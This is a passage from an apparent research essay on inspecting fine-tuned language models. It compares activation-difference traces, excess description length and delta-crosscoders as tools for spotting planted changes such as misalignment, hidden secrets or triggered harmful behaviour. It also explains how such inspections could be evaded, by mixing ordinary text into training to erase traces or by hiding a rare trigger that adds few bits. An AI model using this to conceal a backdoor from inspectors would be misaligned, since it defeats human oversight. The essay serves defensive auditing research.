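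Shenfeld and colleagues give a reason to suspect this. They studied forgetting, the loss of old skills during fine-tuning, which is usually worse in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. A model given supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot no more than that second model had. In a small image-classification task, the KL divergence between the outputs of the old and new models closely predicted forgetting ($R^2$ of 0.96). Measures of how far the weights (0.34 to 0.58) or activations (0.52 to 0.55) had moved were much less predictive. Predicting forgetting is a simpler problem than identifying a change of disposition, and the internal measurements already predicted it poorly.

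### Traces in the activations

Activations can at least show an inspector what a model was trained on. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

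$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

They then translated this vector into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model to see what it would write. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the vector to that model and asked it for a joke, it answered about high-growth stocks. They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

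The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about investments, shifting the activations toward investments on every input helps the model fit the data, and nothing in training penalizes the shift on other inputs. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model also learned less well what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

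A developer who mixes ordinary text into the training data, perhaps just to get a better model, may leave no obvious trace of a harmful change, so an inspector who finds no trace can't rule out such a change. Minder and colleagues also warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with ordinary, broad post-training.

The method also doesn't separate new beliefs from new dispositions, since both left readable traces. Of the 33 models, 20 had learned false facts, six had become broadly misaligned, six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints, and one had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. The traces mostly reveal the subject of the training data, and a model can learn a skill or a habit from data on any subject.

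### How quickly a change reverses

Reverse fine-tuning showed that some of the letter-counting networks had kept their old skill. A natural guess is that dispositions reverse quickly and capabilities slowly.

How quickly fine-tuning can be reversed depends on the behavior the model is returning to, regardless of what it learned in between. Suppose one model is trained to comply where it used to refuse, and another is trained to write in a new language instead of English. The first changed a disposition and the second gained a capability, yet both could return to their old behavior quickly because both probably still have it. A more relevant test is to train each model back to its old behavior and then repeat the original fine-tuning. If the second model relearns the language much faster than it first learned it, the reversal probably only hid the language.

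The speed also depends on the learning rate, the similarity between the old and new data, and how the researcher tests for a return. For example, a misaligned model may seem to have recovered when asked ordinary questions but still give harmful answers to prompts that resemble its training data.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures the learning process instead of the finished network. It equals the number of bits needed to encode the training answers while the model is learning, minus the number needed to encode equally many new answers with the final model.

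If $L(i)$ is the average number of bits per new answer after $i$ examples, the expected value after a single pass through $n$ examples is

$$\text{EDL}(n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(L(i) - L(n)\big)$$

Suppose two models start at 1 bit per answer and eventually reach 0.1. The first already has the skill and only needs to see what the question is asking, so it reaches 0.1 after one example. The second has to learn the skill, and stays at 1 bit until its 500th example, when everything falls into place. With 100 examples, the first model has an EDL of $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ bits, because only the first answer was expensive. The second has an EDL of zero, since nothing it has absorbed yet helps with new questions. With 500 examples, its EDL is $500 \times 0.9$, or 450 bits. Dividing by the number of examples gives:

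| Training examples | Skill already present, bits per example | Skill learned, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.0018 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.00018 | 0.09 |

Donoway and colleagues expect that when training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and the total stays small. When training teaches a skill, they expect that EDL per example may rise at first, and that the total is large. One reason for a rise is that some tasks have many parts. If a task has 50 separate rules and each example illustrates one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all, and until then each new rule can make the model better at the whole task.

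The difference in shape is less fundamental than it looks. Suppose instead that the cost falls smoothly toward its final value, as $L(i) = a + b\,e^{-i/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ means slower learning. Then

$$\frac{\text{EDL}(n)}{n} \approx b\left(\frac{1 - e^{-n/\tau}}{n/\tau} - e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

For any $\tau$, this rises to a peak at about $1.8\tau$ examples and then falls. A model with $\tau = 5$ peaks at about 9 examples, and one with $\tau = 500$ at about 900. A researcher whose smallest dataset has 50 examples will therefore see the first curve only fall, but will see the second rise before it falls. The curves have the same shape and differ in how fast the model learns, so EDL seems better suited to measuring how much a model had to learn than to distinguishing a change of disposition from a gain in capability.

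EDL has good experimental support as a measure of whether a model already had a skill. Donoway and colleagues describe a companion study on Llama, Qwen and other models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, EDL fell to nearly zero. When they taught a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication in operator notation, a task that had shown the teaching pattern switched to the elicitation pattern and needed 10 to 100 times less information.

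However, EDL doesn't distinguish dispositions from capabilities, because the number of bits depends on how unfamiliar the rule is. Training a model to refuse more of the requests it already recognizes as harmful should take few bits. Training it to refuse whenever the number of letters in a request is divisible by seven should take many, although refusal is a disposition in both cases.

Rare behavior is a more serious problem for an inspector. A rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on a share $\pi$ of inputs lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$ bits. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to behave harmfully in response to a trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 examples. If the rule saves 5 bits each time, learning it can add at most about 5 bits to the EDL of a 10,000-example dataset, so a dangerous new rule could look like harmless elicitation. The inspector would also need the developer's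 training data or a record of the losses during training, because EDL can't be computed from the finished model alone.

### Finding a change and saying what it does

None of these measurements shows how a change will affect the model's behavior. An inspector has to find the change and then work out its effects, and tools that are good at one task can be poor at the other.

Ordinary crosscoders, which learn one list of features for two models, tend to miss the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. They are trained to reconstruct activations with a limited number of active features. If a shared feature appears on one token in ten and a changed feature of the same size appears on one in 1,000, leaving out the changed feature adds only a hundredth as much reconstruction error as leaving out the shared one. The crosscoder will therefore usually use its features to represent something else.

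Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here $W^{\text{ft}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ hold the directions for the two models, and $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the features reserved for differences, which make up 80 percent of the dictionary. In ten models with misaligned behavior, false beliefs or other planted changes, the method found directions that caused the trained behavior when the researchers steered with them. The method did about as well as the simpler activation differences that Minder and colleagues used.

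The reserved group is meant to capture any difference, including an old feature that has become stronger, so a feature's place in it isn't evidence that fine-tuning created the feature. Kassem and colleagues therefore also steer the base model with each direction they find. If the behavior appears, the base model could already produce it. Failure to elicit the behavior doesn't necessarily mean the base model lacked the ability, because steering failed in the password experiments even though the skill was present.

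An inspector who finds the feature must still decide what to call it. In one misaligned model, the strongest feature responded to sexualized language, role-play, manipulative persuasion, and cryptocurrency and risky investments. The researchers call this a toxic persona, but a person could reasonably describe it as a mixture of topics from disreputable websites. An inspector who thought it was a persona might look next for deception in unrelated conversations, while one who thought it was a mixture of topics might check answers about sex and money. Only behavioral tests could show which label better predicts what the model does.

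### A decisive experiment

Nearly all the comparisons so far vary several things at once. For example, reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in its data, its learning rate and often its goal. A better experiment would keep the data, compute and method the same, and vary only whether the training targets a disposition or a capability and whether the base model already had the mechanisms it needed.

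The letter-counting task could be used for this. Researchers would pretrain two small models on the same text plus some documents that state how many letters various passages contain. One model would see correct counts. The other would see the same documents with the counts shuffled, so that it learned the format without learning to count. They would then fine-tune copies of each model in two ways, on the same passages:

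- **For a capability**, the model says whether the number of letters is divisible by seven.
- **For a disposition**, the model answers a simple question about the passage, politely if the number is divisible by seven and curtly if it isn't.

Both base models could already write politely and curtly. Half the passages would have counts divisible by seven, so each example would carry one bit of information about the rule in either version. The design would fill all four cells of the table. The researchers would repeat each run several times with the same number of steps, learning rate and number format.

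Each proposed sign could then be scored. Suppose the average EDL for the disposition was 10 bits with counting already learned and 300 without it, and the figures for the capability were 12 and 310. Having to learn counting would raise EDL by 294 bits on average, while switching from the disposition to the capability would raise it by 6. EDL would indicate whether the model already had the skill, but it would be nearly useless for telling dispositions from capabilities. A sign that could tell them apart would have to group the two politeness-trained models together, even though only one of them had to learn to count.

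The researchers can't match the models on both training steps and accuracy, because a model that has to learn counting will need more steps to reach the same accuracy as one that can already count. They would have to compare the models at equal steps and again at equal accuracy, and distrust any sign that appeared in only one comparison, since it might just reflect the amount of training.

The model that learned to count in order to be polite seems to have gained a capability as well. It did by the definition Jain and colleagues use, because a simple probe could now read the answer from its activations. The same may be true of any new disposition that depends on recognizing a new kind of situation. If so, inspectors might learn more by asking what a model can newly recognize than by trying to classify each change as a disposition or a capability.

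*Bits That Count*, the companion to the paper on EDL, reports something close to half of this experiment. Its controlled experiments varied whether a model had relevant knowledge before training, and the EDL patterns changed accordingly. But the tasks were mostly skills, such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Instruction following is closer to a disposition, but comparing it with arithmetic also changes the data. For the other half, researchers could take two models of the same kind, one that had already learned multiplication and one that hadn't, and train both to answer curtly whenever the product of two numbers in the prompt was greater than 500.
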